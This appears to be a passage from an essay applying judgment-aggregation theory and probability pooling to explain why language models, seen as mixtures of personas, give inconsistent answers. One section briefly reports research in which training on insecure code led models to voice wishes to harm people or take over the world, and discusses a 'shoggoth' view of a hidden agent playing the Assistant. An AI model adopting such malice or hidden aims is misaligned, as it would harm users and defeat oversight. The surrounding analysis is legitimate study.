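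Every language model satisfies the formula for some choice of components, so we learn very little from the formula alone. For example, it holds exactly if we treat each possible document as a "persona" that writes only that document, and use the documents' probabilities as the weights. The first premise has content only if the components are recognisable characters that have views on many questions and keep them from one context to the next. Whether a real model has such components is an empirical question.

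### What researchers have shown about updating

The main source for the idea that models update in this way is *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). It is about a different phenomenon, in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the context. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody trained it to match names with nationalities. Xie, Liang and colleagues asked why a model trained only to predict text should be able to do this.

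Xie and colleagues assumed that each training document has a hidden "concept", which determines how its words follow one another, and that the model has learned the distribution of documents perfectly. Such a model's predictions are averages over concepts, weighted by how probable each concept is given the context. They proved that, as examples accumulate, all the weight moves to the concept that generated them, and the model's most probable answer becomes the best available one. The proof requires each example to carry enough information about the concept to outweigh the effect of the unnatural jumps between examples. If some concepts are too similar to tell apart, which may happen when concepts vary continuously, the model can still make extra errors, but the bound on these errors shrinks as the examples get longer.

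Xie and colleagues then trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents built from five concepts. The networks' accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when all the training documents shared one concept or when the examples came from concepts absent from training. These results fit the Bayesian account, but reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. If the examples were independent evidence, Bayes' rule would give the same weights in any order.

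A concept in this theory need not be a person. In the example about nationalities, the concept is the usual layout of a short biography (name, then nationality, then occupation). *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that researchers define concepts in various ways and that any hidden information that helps with the task can serve as one. It also lists how models acquire concepts from their training text as a key challenge. The theorem therefore shows how weights could shift between personas if a model has them, but not whether it has them.

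### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues extend the Bayesian picture from the context to training. In their persona selection model, pre-training gives a model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant might be like, and post-training updates this distribution. Each reply that developers reward counts as evidence that the Assistant is the sort of character who would give it.

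Their best evidence comes from training that has surprisingly broad effects. When researchers trained models to write code with security holes in reply to ordinary requests, the models' output also began to include wishes to harm people or take over the world. Someone who plants security holes is more likely than other people to be malicious, though the two behaviors have no obvious link as skills. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same replies did not have this effect, presumably because complying was no longer a sign of malice. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then also gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century.

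Evidence also comes from the networks' internal activity. Marks and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strengthened when training made the model malicious. The pattern also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, and adjusting the pattern let the researchers increase or reduce the bad behaviour. Other work has located the Assistant near helpful, professional human characters in a space of personas that exists before post-training.

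The Assistant sometimes talks as if it were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers have no reason to reward such claims, so they probably come from the human characters on which the model bases the Assistant.

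In the persona selection model, post-training leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant, which each conversation narrows further. Marks and colleagues say explicitly that the Assistant need not be one coherent persona across contexts. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form, in which the model simulates a mixture of Assistants. But most of the evidence is about character traits such as malice, and two versions of the Assistant could differ in temperament while agreeing about the minimum wage. The case of the archaic bird names is the closest to the evidence the argument requires, because a change of persona there changed a factual judgment.

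### Where a judgment is formed

Even if the Assistant is a persona, something else in the model might affect what it says. Marks and colleagues compare several views of what, if anything, that is. The shoggoth in the table is a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, which AI researchers often draw wearing a friendly mask. The last column shows what each view implies for judgments.

| Picture | What lies behind the Assistant | Where the judgment is formed |
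|---|---|---|
| Operating system | a neutral simulation with no goals of its own | in the Assistant persona |
| Router | a simple mechanism that selects which persona to present | in the selected persona, which may change with the question |
| Shoggoth | an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own ends | in the agent, which can override the Assistant |
| Actor | another human-like persona that plays the Assistant | in the Assistant if the actor is faithful, otherwise partly in the actor |
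| Author | the writer of a story in which the Assistant is a character | partly in the plot, which may require the Assistant to change |

The argument that a model is inconsistent because it simulates many personas fits best if the model is like an operating system, since nothing above the personas could then reconcile their views. If the model is like a shoggoth or an unfaithful actor, it might have consistent judgments of its own and make the Assistant express them, in which case the personas' separate views would not matter. If it is like an author, it might write contradictions on purpose because the story is about someone who goes back on their word.

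The router can produce the same contradiction without combining anyone's judgments. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to present Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Neither persona lies or contradicts itself, but to the user, the model appears to know about 2024 except for the Olympics. Similarly, if a critic of minimum wages answers the question about jobs, a supporter answers the one about poverty, and either of them answers whether both are true, the user gets yes, yes and no.

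Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence settles which picture is right. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file, much as a base model would. This counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view, since an agent with its own aims should show some sign of them outside conversations.

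Another test counts against the idea that the model merely predicts text. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss decides between a puzzle about dice (heads) and a request for help with poisoning a city's water (tails). The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the user was supposed to be writing. Defenders of the operating system view can reply that post-training strengthens the Assistant's traits in every persona. That reply is consistent with their view, but it means that the personas are not independent of one another.

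### Separate individuals or points in a space

Social choice theory starts from a list of individuals, each with a judgment set. Andreas built the encyclopedia to have three types of author, but a real model's personas may not divide so clearly. Shanahan and colleagues speak of an infinity of characters. Chen and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues discuss, found that traits such as flattery and evil correspond to directions in a network's internal activity, and that a prompt or further training can move the model along them. The direction for evil breaks down further into psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. These findings suggest that a persona is better described as a position on many scales at once than as a separate individual.

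It is also unclear which processes count as personas. The online discussion *What is a good mathematical framing for ‘personas’?* includes a proposal to start from all the distinct processes that produce text in the training data and count as personas only those that are human-like or pursue goals. A sum over personas is an awkward description of some of the text a model must predict, such as a tide table, where the next entry depends on how the world works and hardly at all on anyone's character.

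Having many personas that differ only gradually does not free the model from the discursive dilemma. Two propositions and their conjunction allow only four complete and consistent judgment sets: accepting both propositions, only the first, only the second, or neither. Every persona whose judgments are complete and consistent therefore falls into one of four groups. The weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in the minimum wage example could belong to three people or to three regions of a continuous space, and the weighted majority would give the same answers. The argument depends on each persona really having a complete and consistent judgment set.

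### How consistent a simulated persona is

The people who wrote the training text sometimes contradict themselves, and a model that predicts them well has to do the same. A third of the authors in Andreas's encyclopedia believed contradictions, and the trained model imitated those authors about as often as they appeared. Andreas thinks that real documents are mostly coherent, at least locally. This supports the second premise within a page or so of text, but less so across all of an author's opinions, which rarely appear together in one document.

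A simulated persona may also have no judgment on many questions. In twenty questions, the program has not chosen an object until it names one. Similarly, a few lines from a supporter of minimum wages don't determine what this person thinks about rent control, so the model answers with what people who write such lines tend to think. Its answer on rent control may come from one supporter and its answer on housing supply from another. These answers can conflict even if both supporters are consistent, because the persona that seems to hold both views is a mixture of different people.

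More context should make a persona more definite, and Kang found evidence that it does. Kang had base models write first-person life stories and then answer opinion surveys as the people in the stories. Their answers to related questions were more consistent than those of personas specified in other ways, and longer, more coherent stories increased consistency further. Kang measured consistency by how strongly the answers to related questions correlate, which is a weaker requirement than logical consistency, since a respondent could score well and still accept two claims while rejecting their conjunction.

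The second premise is therefore an idealisation. This causes no problem in List and Pettit's theorem, but anyone explaining a real model's contradictions can't take the premise for granted, because a single persona may contradict itself.

### One stock of knowledge, and "3 + 5 = 8"

Personas all depend on the same network, so they share much of its knowledge and many of its mistakes, whereas human judges each have their own memory and reasoning. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author whose character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, or may not know better. They attribute many strange errors to the second cause, such as when a model that is good at mathematics ranks 9.11 above 9.9. If the network cannot do a sum, no persona can do it reliably, and changing the weights on the personas will not help.

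Personas can still differ in how they use this shared knowledge. Andreas describes tests of GPT-3 models on questions whose most common online answer is wrong. About 38% of answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The prompts gave no information about the questions, so the models had some knowledge that they used for one character and not for another. But even the professor got 42% of the questions wrong. When all the personas share an error, a contradiction that results from it is not due to disagreement among them.

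Marks and colleagues think that Claude Haiku 4.5 was trying and failing to simulate a persona when it contradicted itself about 3 + 5 = 8, because its two expectations of the Assistant conflicted. They admit that people don't often change their minds like this about simple facts, so the episode looks like evidence that the model wasn't simulating anyone. They compare the model to an actor who has received contradictory stage directions and cannot make one believable character out of them.

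On this reading, the conflict is between two beliefs about a single character. A mixture of two consistent personas, one who says no and one who is good at arithmetic, explains the episode poorly. After the reasoning confirmed the sum, Bayes' rule should have moved most of the weight to the persona who is good at arithmetic and made "no" unlikely. Once the model had written "no", the weight should have moved towards the other persona, who would defend that answer. Instead, the model reversed itself both times. It may have had a tendency to start such answers with "no" that has little to do with any character, and Marks and colleagues point to a strong bias of this kind.

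The way Marks and colleagues handle the case also makes the persona selection model hard to refute. If behaviour that resembles a person's counts as evidence for it, and behaviour that doesn't counts as a clumsy attempt at simulation, few observations could count against it. It would be easier to test with independent evidence of an attempted simulation, such as internal activity showing that the language model represents both expectations of the Assistant just before it contradicts itself. They report no such evidence for this case.

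## How a mixture of personas becomes one answer

The mixture formula gives probabilities, which a program uses to choose the answers a user sees. Whether those answers are consistent with each other depends partly on how the program chooses them. To isolate this effect, suppose that the model is exactly a weighted mixture of personas, that each persona has a complete and consistent judgment set and always answers according to it, and that the wording of a question doesn't change the weights.

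The following invented example has the same three types of persona as the minimum wage example, but the economist now has the smallest weight.

| Persona | Weight | Costs jobs (*p*) | Reduces poverty (*q*) | Does both (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the economist | 0.30 | yes | yes | yes |
| B, the critic | 0.36 | yes | no | no |
| C, the supporter | 0.34 | no | yes | no |
| Probability of "yes" | | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

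### Why the probabilities are coherent

As before, the probability of "yes" to a question is the total weight of the personas who would say yes, so for *p* it is 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66. This is a linear pool, a weighted average of several probability assignments that uses the same weights for every proposition. Each persona assigns a probability of 1 to the propositions it accepts and 0 to those it rejects.

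A linear pool of coherent probabilities is always coherent. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, gives a one-line proof. List the possibilities so that exactly one of them must be true, which here means *p* and *q* both true, only *p* true, only *q* true, or neither. Each persona's probabilities for the four possibilities sum to 1. The pool's probabilities therefore sum to

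0.30 × 1 + 0.36 × 1 + 0.34 × 1 = 1.

The pool assigns the four possibilities probabilities of 0.30, 0.36, 0.34 and 0. The first two add up to 0.66 for *p*, and the first and third add up to 0.64 for *q*, as in the table. All three personas accept that minimum wages do at least one of the two things, and the pool also assigns that claim a probability of 1.

No dilemma has arisen yet. Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, make the same point about votes. If each member of a group has consistent and complete judgments, the shares of members who accept each proposition behave like probabilities. A court of such judges would therefore never contradict itself if it reported only how many of them accept each proposition.

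The proof applies only if the personas are coherent. In Pettigrew's example, two epidemiologists each assign one credence to the next flu pandemic coming in a certain year and another to it not coming that year. Amira's credences are 0.5 and 0.1, and Benito's are 0.2 and 0.6. Weighting Amira by 0.4 and Benito by 0.6 gives pooled credences of 0.32 and 0.40, which sum to 0.72 instead of 1. If a model's personas are incoherent, its probabilities can be incoherent too, even before any voting takes place.

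Pooling probabilities also avoids the dictatorship theorems. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (Dietrich and List, 2017) requires the collective probability of each event to depend only on the individual probabilities of that event, and the group to respect certain kinds of unanimity. If the events are connected closely enough, only linear pools meet these requirements, but the weights can be anything. With yes-or-no judgments, similar requirements leave only dictatorships, because each judgment has to be 1 or 0. A weighted average of ones and zeros is sure to be 1 or 0 only if one individual has all the weight.

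### Asking each question in a separate conversation

The trouble starts when the program has to answer yes or no. Each way of producing answers corresponds to a way of combining judgments.

| How the program answers | Corresponding rule | Answers to *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, separate conversations | weighted majority on each proposition | yes, yes, no |
| Most frequent of many samples, separate conversations | the same, with a small chance of error | almost always yes, yes, no |
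| One sample per question, separate conversations | a new persona drawn at random for each question | inconsistent 47% of the time |
| One sample per question, one conversation | one persona drawn at random for all questions | always one persona's judgment set |
| Greedy decoding, one conversation | majority voting in which outvoted personas lose their votes | consistent, but dependent on the order |

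When the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", greedy decoding picks the one backed by more than half of the personas' total weight. If the user asks each question in a separate conversation, the personas have their original weights each time, so greedy decoding is proposition-wise majority voting by the personas. It returns yes, yes and no every time the user asks the three questions this way.

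Raising the threshold to two thirds would remove this contradiction, but the only claim to pass would be that minimum wages don't do both, which has a probability of 0.70. The model would then give no judgment on jobs or on poverty. Ivanovska and Slavkovik (2019), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments*, study rules of this kind, which pool probabilities and then "crispify" them into yes-or-no judgments. Under their rules, the user can choose a different threshold for each proposition, and some propositions may end up without a judgment.

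Pivato (2008), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Probabilistic Judgement Aggregation*, proved that no method of turning each proposition's probability into a verdict can always give a complete and consistent set of verdicts, so long as it turns a probability of 1 into yes and 0 into no. This holds even if the method treats each proposition differently. Dietrich and List derive a similar result from the version of Arrow's theorem for judgments.

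The dilemma can appear even when the personas are uncertain. In one of Pivato's examples, three jurors assign probabilities to a carbon dioxide forecast, to the claim that this much carbon dioxide would raise the temperature by a certain amount, and to the claim that the temperature will rise by that amount.

| | Carbon dioxide reaches the level | If it does, the temperature rises | The temperature rises |
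|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Juror 2 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Juror 3 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The averages are coherent, but when a threshold of one half turns them into yes-or-no verdicts, the jury accepts both premises of a valid argument and rejects its conclusion.

### Taking the most frequent answer

A common way to get better answers from a language model, called self-consistency, is to ask the same question many times, let the model reason differently each time, and keep the most frequent final answer. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes the probability of an answer as the sum of the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that lead to it, and calls the total for the most likely answer the model's "internal consensus". Adding up every line of reasoning is not feasible,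 so self-consistency estimates these probabilities from a sample and picks the answer by majority vote, as *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

The method makes answers to one question more stable but, despite its name, does not make answers to different questions consistent with each other. In the example, a single sample per question produces the contradictory answers "yes, yes, no" about 30% of the time. Voting over 101 samples per question raises this to over 99%, because it removes the randomness that sometimes hid the contradiction.

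Power sampling raises the probability of each complete output, including its reasoning, to a power and rescales the results, which favors outputs that are individually likely. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) argues that this is the wrong target because a good answer is one that many plausible lines of reasoning support. Its method applies the power to the probabilities of the final answers instead. An approximate version beat standard power sampling on mathematics and coding benchmarks and was orders of magnitude faster.

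A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, so it makes sense to count every route to that answer as support. But the personas in the example disagree about the facts. Suppose that each output begins with a sentence that reveals who is speaking, so that every question has three possible outputs, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.36 and 0.34. If the power is high enough, power sampling almost always picks the critic's output, which is the most probable, and gives yes, no and no. These answers are consistent. Applied to the final answers instead, the same power gives yes, yes and no. For *q* alone, "yes" has more support (0.64) than the critic's "no" (0.36), but choosing the answer with more support on every question produces the contradiction.

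### One sample per question

If the program asks each question in a separate conversation and samples one answer, each answer comes from a randomly chosen persona. The critic may answer the question about jobs, the supporter the one about poverty, and the economist the one about both. Four of the possible combinations of answers are inconsistent. Because the conversations are independent, the probability of each combination is the product of the probabilities of its three answers.

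| *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 0.66 × 0.64 × 0.70 = 0.296 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.66 × 0.36 × 0.30 = 0.071 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.34 × 0.64 × 0.30 = 0.065 |
| no | no | yes | 0.34 × 0.36 × 0.30 = 0.037 |
| | | Total | 0.469 |

The user therefore gets an inconsistent set about 47% of the time. In the last three combinations, the model accepts the conjunction but rejects at least one of its parts. A majority of consistent personas can never do that, because everyone who accepts the conjunction also accepts both parts. If a model often makes this mistake under greedy decoding, something other than a mixture of consistent personas must be causing it.

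When the three answers are consistent, it is mostly by luck. The same persona supplies all three only about 11% of the time (0.30³ + 0.36³ + 0.34³). About 9% of the time, the model answers no to everything, a consistent position that none of the personas holds.

### Sampling in one conversation

If the user asks all three questions in one conversation, each answer becomes part of the context for the next. Suppose the user asks about jobs first and the model samples "yes". The supporter would never give that answer, so Bayes' rule reduces the supporter's weight to 0. The economist's weight rises to 0.30/0.66, or about 0.45, and the critic's to 0.36/0.66, or about 0.55. The probability of "yes" to the question about poverty falls from 0.64 to about 0.45.

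If the model samples "yes" again, only the economist is left, and the answer to the question about both must be yes. If it samples "no", only the critic is left, and the answer to that question must be no. Either way, the answers match one persona's judgment set. The probability of getting the economist's set is 0.66 × 0.30/0.66 = 0.30, which is the economist's original weight. The same cancellation works for every persona and every order of questions, so the result is the same as if the model had drawn one persona at the start and let it answer everything, although, as in the game of twenty questions, it doesn't need to choose one in advance.

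The guarantee holds only if the personas stick to their judgments. Suppose each one gives the answer in its judgment set only 90% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, independently for each question. If all the questions are asked in one conversation, the chance of an inconsistent set of answers rises from zero to about 20%. If each is asked in a separate conversation, the chance hardly changes and is about 46%. Asking everything in one conversation removes contradictions between personas but not those within a persona. Any contradictions that remain therefore suggest that the personas are unreliable or that the model does not update the weights it gives them as Bayes' rule requires.

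### Greedy decoding depends on the order

In the ideal mixture, greedy decoding is also consistent within one conversation. The model always picks an answer that at least one of the remaining personas would give, so at least one persona agrees with everything it has said. But the question that comes first can affect which persona that is.

If the user asks about jobs first, the model answers yes, because *p* has a probability of 0.66. The supporter drops out, and the critic now outweighs the economist by 0.55 to 0.45, so the model answers no about poverty. If the user asks about poverty first, the model answers yes and the critic drops out. The supporter then outweighs the economist by 0.53 to 0.47, so the model answers no about jobs. One user is told that minimum wages reduce employment but not poverty, and another is told that they reduce poverty but not employment. No randomness is involved,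 and neither user sees a contradiction.

Groups that decide one question at a time face a similar problem. In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, List (2002) analyses a procedure in which a group follows its initial view on each new proposition unless its earlier decisions already settle the matter. Under this procedure, a government that has committed to low taxes must reject spending it would have approved if the spending had come up first. When the initial views are majority verdicts, the group's decisions are always consistent but may depend on the order in which it considers the propositions.

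In List's procedure, members who lose the vote on *p* still vote on *q* as before, whereas in the mixture, personas who would have answered *p* differently lose their weight. The table shows each procedure's answers in the example, always in the order *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*".

| Order of questions | Majority voting bound by earlier decisions | Greedy decoding in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, *q*, both | yes, yes, yes | yes, no, no |
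| *q*, *p*, both | yes, yes, yes | no, yes, no |
| *p*, both, *q* | yes, no, no | yes, no, no |
| *q*, both, *p* | no, yes, no | no, yes, no |
| both, *p*, *q* | yes, no, no | yes, no, no |
| both, *q*, *p* | no, yes, no | yes, no, no |

*The Condorcet set* studies the consistent judgment sets that majority voting can reach in this way under some order of the questions. In the example, these are the three personas' judgment sets. Greedy decoding never reaches the economist's set, although the economist agrees with the majority on jobs and poverty.

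In List's model, the order of questions makes no difference if the majority verdicts are already consistent and complete. In the mixture, it can make a difference even then. Suppose that personas who accept both claims have a weight of 0.30, those who accept only *p* 0.25, those who accept only *q* 0.15, and those who accept neither 0.30. In separate conversations, greedy decoding gives yes to *p* (0.55), no to *q* (0.45) and no to "*p* and *q*" (0.30), which is consistent. If the user asks about *p* first in a single conversation, the model says yes, and the personas who accept both claims then outweigh those who accept only *p*, so it says yes to *q* as well. If the user asks about *q* first, the model says no, and the personas who accept neither claim then outweigh those who accept only *p*, so it says no to *p* too. An experiment showing that a model's answers depend on the order of questions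 therefore does not establish that the model has a discursive dilemma.

### What a linear pool preserves

Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* (2025) lists which properties of individual opinions survive linear pooling. If everyone has the same credence in a proposition, the pooled credence is the same. If their credences differ, the pooled credence lies between the lowest and the highest.

Pooling doesn't preserve probabilistic independence, which is different from the independence condition on aggregation rules. Two propositions are probabilistically independent when learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. This holds when the probability of their conjunction equals the product of their probabilities. In the example, *p* and *q* are independent for each persona. The critic, for instance, gives *p* a probability of 1 and *q* a probability of 0, so the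 product is 0, and the critic also gives the conjunction a probability of 0. In the pool, *p* and *q* are not independent, because the product is 0.66 × 0.64, or about 0.42, while the conjunction has a probability of only 0.30.

In the pool, *p* is therefore evidence against *q*, although it is not for any single persona. A "yes" to the question about jobs lowers the probability of a "yes" to the question about poverty because people who say yes to the first are less likely than others to say yes to the second. The model's probabilities reflect only which opinions go together, but an observer who knew nothing else about the model might conclude that they came from a theory connecting job losses with poverty.

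Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem, which goes back to Laddaga and to Lehrer and Wagner, about two people who both judge two propositions to be independent. A weighted average of their probabilities preserves that independence only if one person has all the weight or the two agree on the probability of at least one of the propositions. Mixing personas who disagree about both propositions will therefore usually make the propositions dependent, even though each persona considers them independent.

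With fixed weights, linear pooling can also give different results depending on whether opinions are averaged before or after learning new evidence. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, Daniel and Fang are equally good judges of horses and want to know whether Sugar will win today. Daniel thinks she probably won yesterday, and Fang thinks she probably didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Daniel gives yesterday's win a probability of 0.9 and Fang gives it 0.1. If she did win, Daniel gives her a 0.6 chance of winning today and Fang gives her 0.2. They then learn that she won. Averaging their updated opinions with equal weights gives her a 0.4 chance today, whereas updating their original average gives 0.56.

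The second figure is higher because the update shifts weight to whoever expected the news. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem by Raiffa according to which the updated pool is again a linear pool, but with each person's weight multiplied by the probability they gave to the evidence and then rescaled. Daniel's weight becomes

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

and 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. This is the same rule that changes the personas' weights as a conversation goes on. Fixed weights would give the right result if everyone had found the evidence equally likely, a case that *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) uses to characterize linear pooling.

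Elkin and Pettigrew think it is reasonable for Daniel to gain influence, since his track record is now better than Fang's. In a language model, the change in the personas' weights also makes the answers within one conversation consistent. Starting a new conversation for each question restores the original weights and discards the evidence about the speaker from earlier answers.

### Why the probability of an answer need not be a belief

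The 0.66 in the example is the share of the weight on personas who would say yes, minimum wages cost jobs. It is not the model's degree of belief in that claim, since each persona is certain one way or the other and none believes it to degree 0.66.

In the original example, every persona is certain but the model's output looks uncertain. The reverse can also happen. Suppose that every persona has a credence of 0.66 in *p* and gives the answer it considers most likely to be right. They would all say yes, so the probability of "yes" would be 1, and the output would show no uncertainty even though every persona is unsure.

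*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) argues that people who treat a model's output probabilities as beliefs confuse three things. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the first is the chance of heads, which is 60%. The second is the probability that a text about a coin toss continues with "heads". This depends on how people write about coins, and they may mention heads more often than it comes up. The third is the probability that a model trained to give the best answer should assign to "heads". This is close to 1, because "heads" is the best prediction for every toss. Base models learn to continue text and chat programs learn to give good answers, so in general neither kind of training makes the output probability equal to the chance of the event.

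Wagner and Abend also discuss a survey that asked American adults whether the Earth is round or flat. About 80% said it was round, 10% said it was flat and 10% were not sure. A model that matched these shares would confidently tell about one user in ten that the Earth is flat. Even if every opinion deserved to be heard, each user would hear only one. And when the scientific evidence is clear, a model should not give a view a 10% probability just because 10% of people hold it.

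Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence as the share of assent in its output. For an ideal mixture of personas, this definition gives a coherent set of numbers, but coherence doesn't make them anyone's beliefs. The definition would work for a model with only one persona, if the probability that it answers yes matched its confidence that yes is right. But the output probability alone doesn't distinguish such a model from one divided among personas that are certain of opposite answers.

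Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability in words or numbers. They acknowledge that stated probabilities are often inaccurate, though better than those read off the output. A mixture adds another problem, because a persona still has to answer. The economist and the critic would say minimum wages are certain to cost jobs, and the supporter would say they certainly don't. A sampled answer would therefore be 100% about two thirds of the time and 0% otherwise. To get 66%, the model would need a persona who knows what the others think and reports the balance of opinion.

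Even a correct report of the average may not be the best estimate. Pivato imagines a square map with an unknown location. One person knows only that the location is in the western half, and another only that it is in the southern half. Each gives the southwestern quarter a probability of one half, so any linear pool of their opinions also gives one half. If they shared what they know, they would be certain that the location is in that quarter. A language model that has learned from both people's writing might have enough information to work this out, but it can't do so by averaging the two personas' answers.

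## Whether the impossibility theorem applies to a language model

With greedy decoding and a separate conversation for each question, a mixture of personas behaves like a group that takes a weighted majority vote on each proposition. List and Pettit proved that no way of combining judgments can satisfy universal domain, anonymity, systematicity and collective rationality all at once. A language model fits some of these conditions better than others, and the theorem may not apply where the fit is poor.

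### One profile or every profile

Universal domain requires a rule to handle every possible profile. If a rule also meets anonymity and systematicity, the theorem implies that it will give an inconsistent or incomplete result for at least one profile, but doesn't imply that it will do so for any particular profile. A trained model in a given context has only one profile, because training has fixed its personas' judgments and the context determines their weights.

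The table applies greedy decoding to three invented profiles, starting with the economist, critic and supporter from before.

| Accept both | Only *p* | Only *q* | Neither | "Yes" to *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66, 0.64, 0.30 | yes, yes, no |
| 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.77, 0.75, 0.52 | yes, yes, yes |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.56, 0.44, 0.20 | yes, no, no |

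The method is the same in every row but produces a contradiction only in the first. The theorem therefore shows only that a language model can be inconsistent. This means developers who choose a decoding method before they know what users will ask can't guarantee consistency. The theorem doesn't help predict what a particular model will answer about minimum wages, which requires knowing the weights.

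A defender of the argument can reply that a model answers questions on thousands of topics in millions of contexts, each with its own profile, so some of these profiles will very probably produce contradictions. This is reasonable, but it depends on how opinions are distributed, which the theorem does not cover. It also leaves open whether the model contradicts itself on one topic in three or one in ten thousand.

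### Unequal weights

Anonymity means that the result doesn't depend on who holds which view. Unequal weights don't always violate this. In the first row of the table, any two of the three personas together have more than half the weight, so greedy decoding gives the same answers as if each persona had one vote.

If four personas have weights of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, the outcome depends on who holds a view. A proposition accepted by only the first and last personas passes with 0.55 of the weight. If the first persona swaps judgments with the third, support falls to 0.25 and the proposition fails. List and Pettit's theorem therefore doesn't cover a model like this, but Pauly and van Hees's does, and it allows only dictatorships.

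In a mixture with fixed weights, a persona with more than half the weight is a dictator, because greedy decoding always gives its answer. Post-training might well produce such a persona. If the Assistant were a single consistent persona with a weight of 0.6 in every conversation, the model would be consistent no matter how many other characters it could imitate. But Marks and colleagues doubt that the Assistant is a single coherent persona, and a mixture of Assistants could give inconsistent judgments, as any other mixture could.

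### A different electorate for each question

Systematicity requires the model to count the personas' judgments in the same way for every proposition. In the example so far, the weights don't depend on how a question is worded. In a real model they probably do, because the question is part of the context and some kinds of people are more likely than others to be writing in that context.

Suppose the question "Do minimum wages cost jobs?" leaves the weights of the economist, critic and supporter at 0.30, 0.36 and 0.34, so the model answers yes. In another conversation, the user asks "Do minimum wages leave jobs untouched?", a phrase that is three times as likely to appear in a supporter's text as in anyone else's. By Bayes' rule, the supporter's weight rises to

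0.34 × 3 / (0.30 + 0.36 + 0.34 × 3) = 0.61.

The supporter says yes to this question and the others say no, so the model outputs yes under greedy decoding. It has now accepted both *p* and not-*p*, although every persona is consistent.

Majority voting with fixed weights can never accept both *p* and not-*p*, because any two majorities of the same group share a member. When the weights change with the question, each question in effect has its own electorate, and a majority of one need not overlap with a majority of another. The model can reject both *p* and not-*p* for the same reason. Shifting weights could therefore explain Qwen3.8-27B's answers, which fixed weights could not.

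This explanation is too flexible because, with the right weights, it fits any combination of answers, as long as at least one persona would give each answer. To test it, researchers would have to measure how a question changes the weights without relying on the answers they want to explain.

Changing weights do not guarantee consistency either. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (Nehama 2018) keeps the independence condition but allows a different rule for each proposition. On the agenda of *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*", the only such rules that are always consistent are oligarchies, provided that each proposition can be accepted or rejected. Under an oligarchy, the group accepts a proposition exactly when every member of a fixed coalition accepts it.

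Leaving ties aside, a weighted majority treats yes and no alike. An oligarchy with two or more members doesn't, since one member can block a yes but not a no. Greedy decoding can therefore be an oligarchy only if the coalition has a single member, which means the same persona must have more than half the weight on every question.

### Declining to answer

Collective rationality requires the group to be complete as well as consistent. A language model that declines to answer or replies that it depends is incomplete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Leaving out a judgment on any one proposition in a minimally inconsistent set removes the contradiction. If the model answers yes about jobs and yes about poverty but doesn't answer whether minimum wages do both, its answers can all be true.

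Many tests of consistency remove this option by allowing only "yes" or "no", so the completeness of the answers comes from the experiment's design. A contradiction in such a test shows how the model answers when it has to choose, and may never appear when a user lets it answer freely.

### How often the dilemma arises in large groups

The theorem doesn't establish how often majority verdicts are inconsistent, so several researchers have tried to work it out. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, assumes that each person independently adopts one of the four possible judgment sets on *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*", with the same probabilities for everyone. The table gives some of the resulting chances of an inconsistent majority verdict.

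| Accept both | Only *p* | Only *q* | Neither | 3 people | 11 people | 101 people | 1,501 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 10% | 24% | 34% | 61% |
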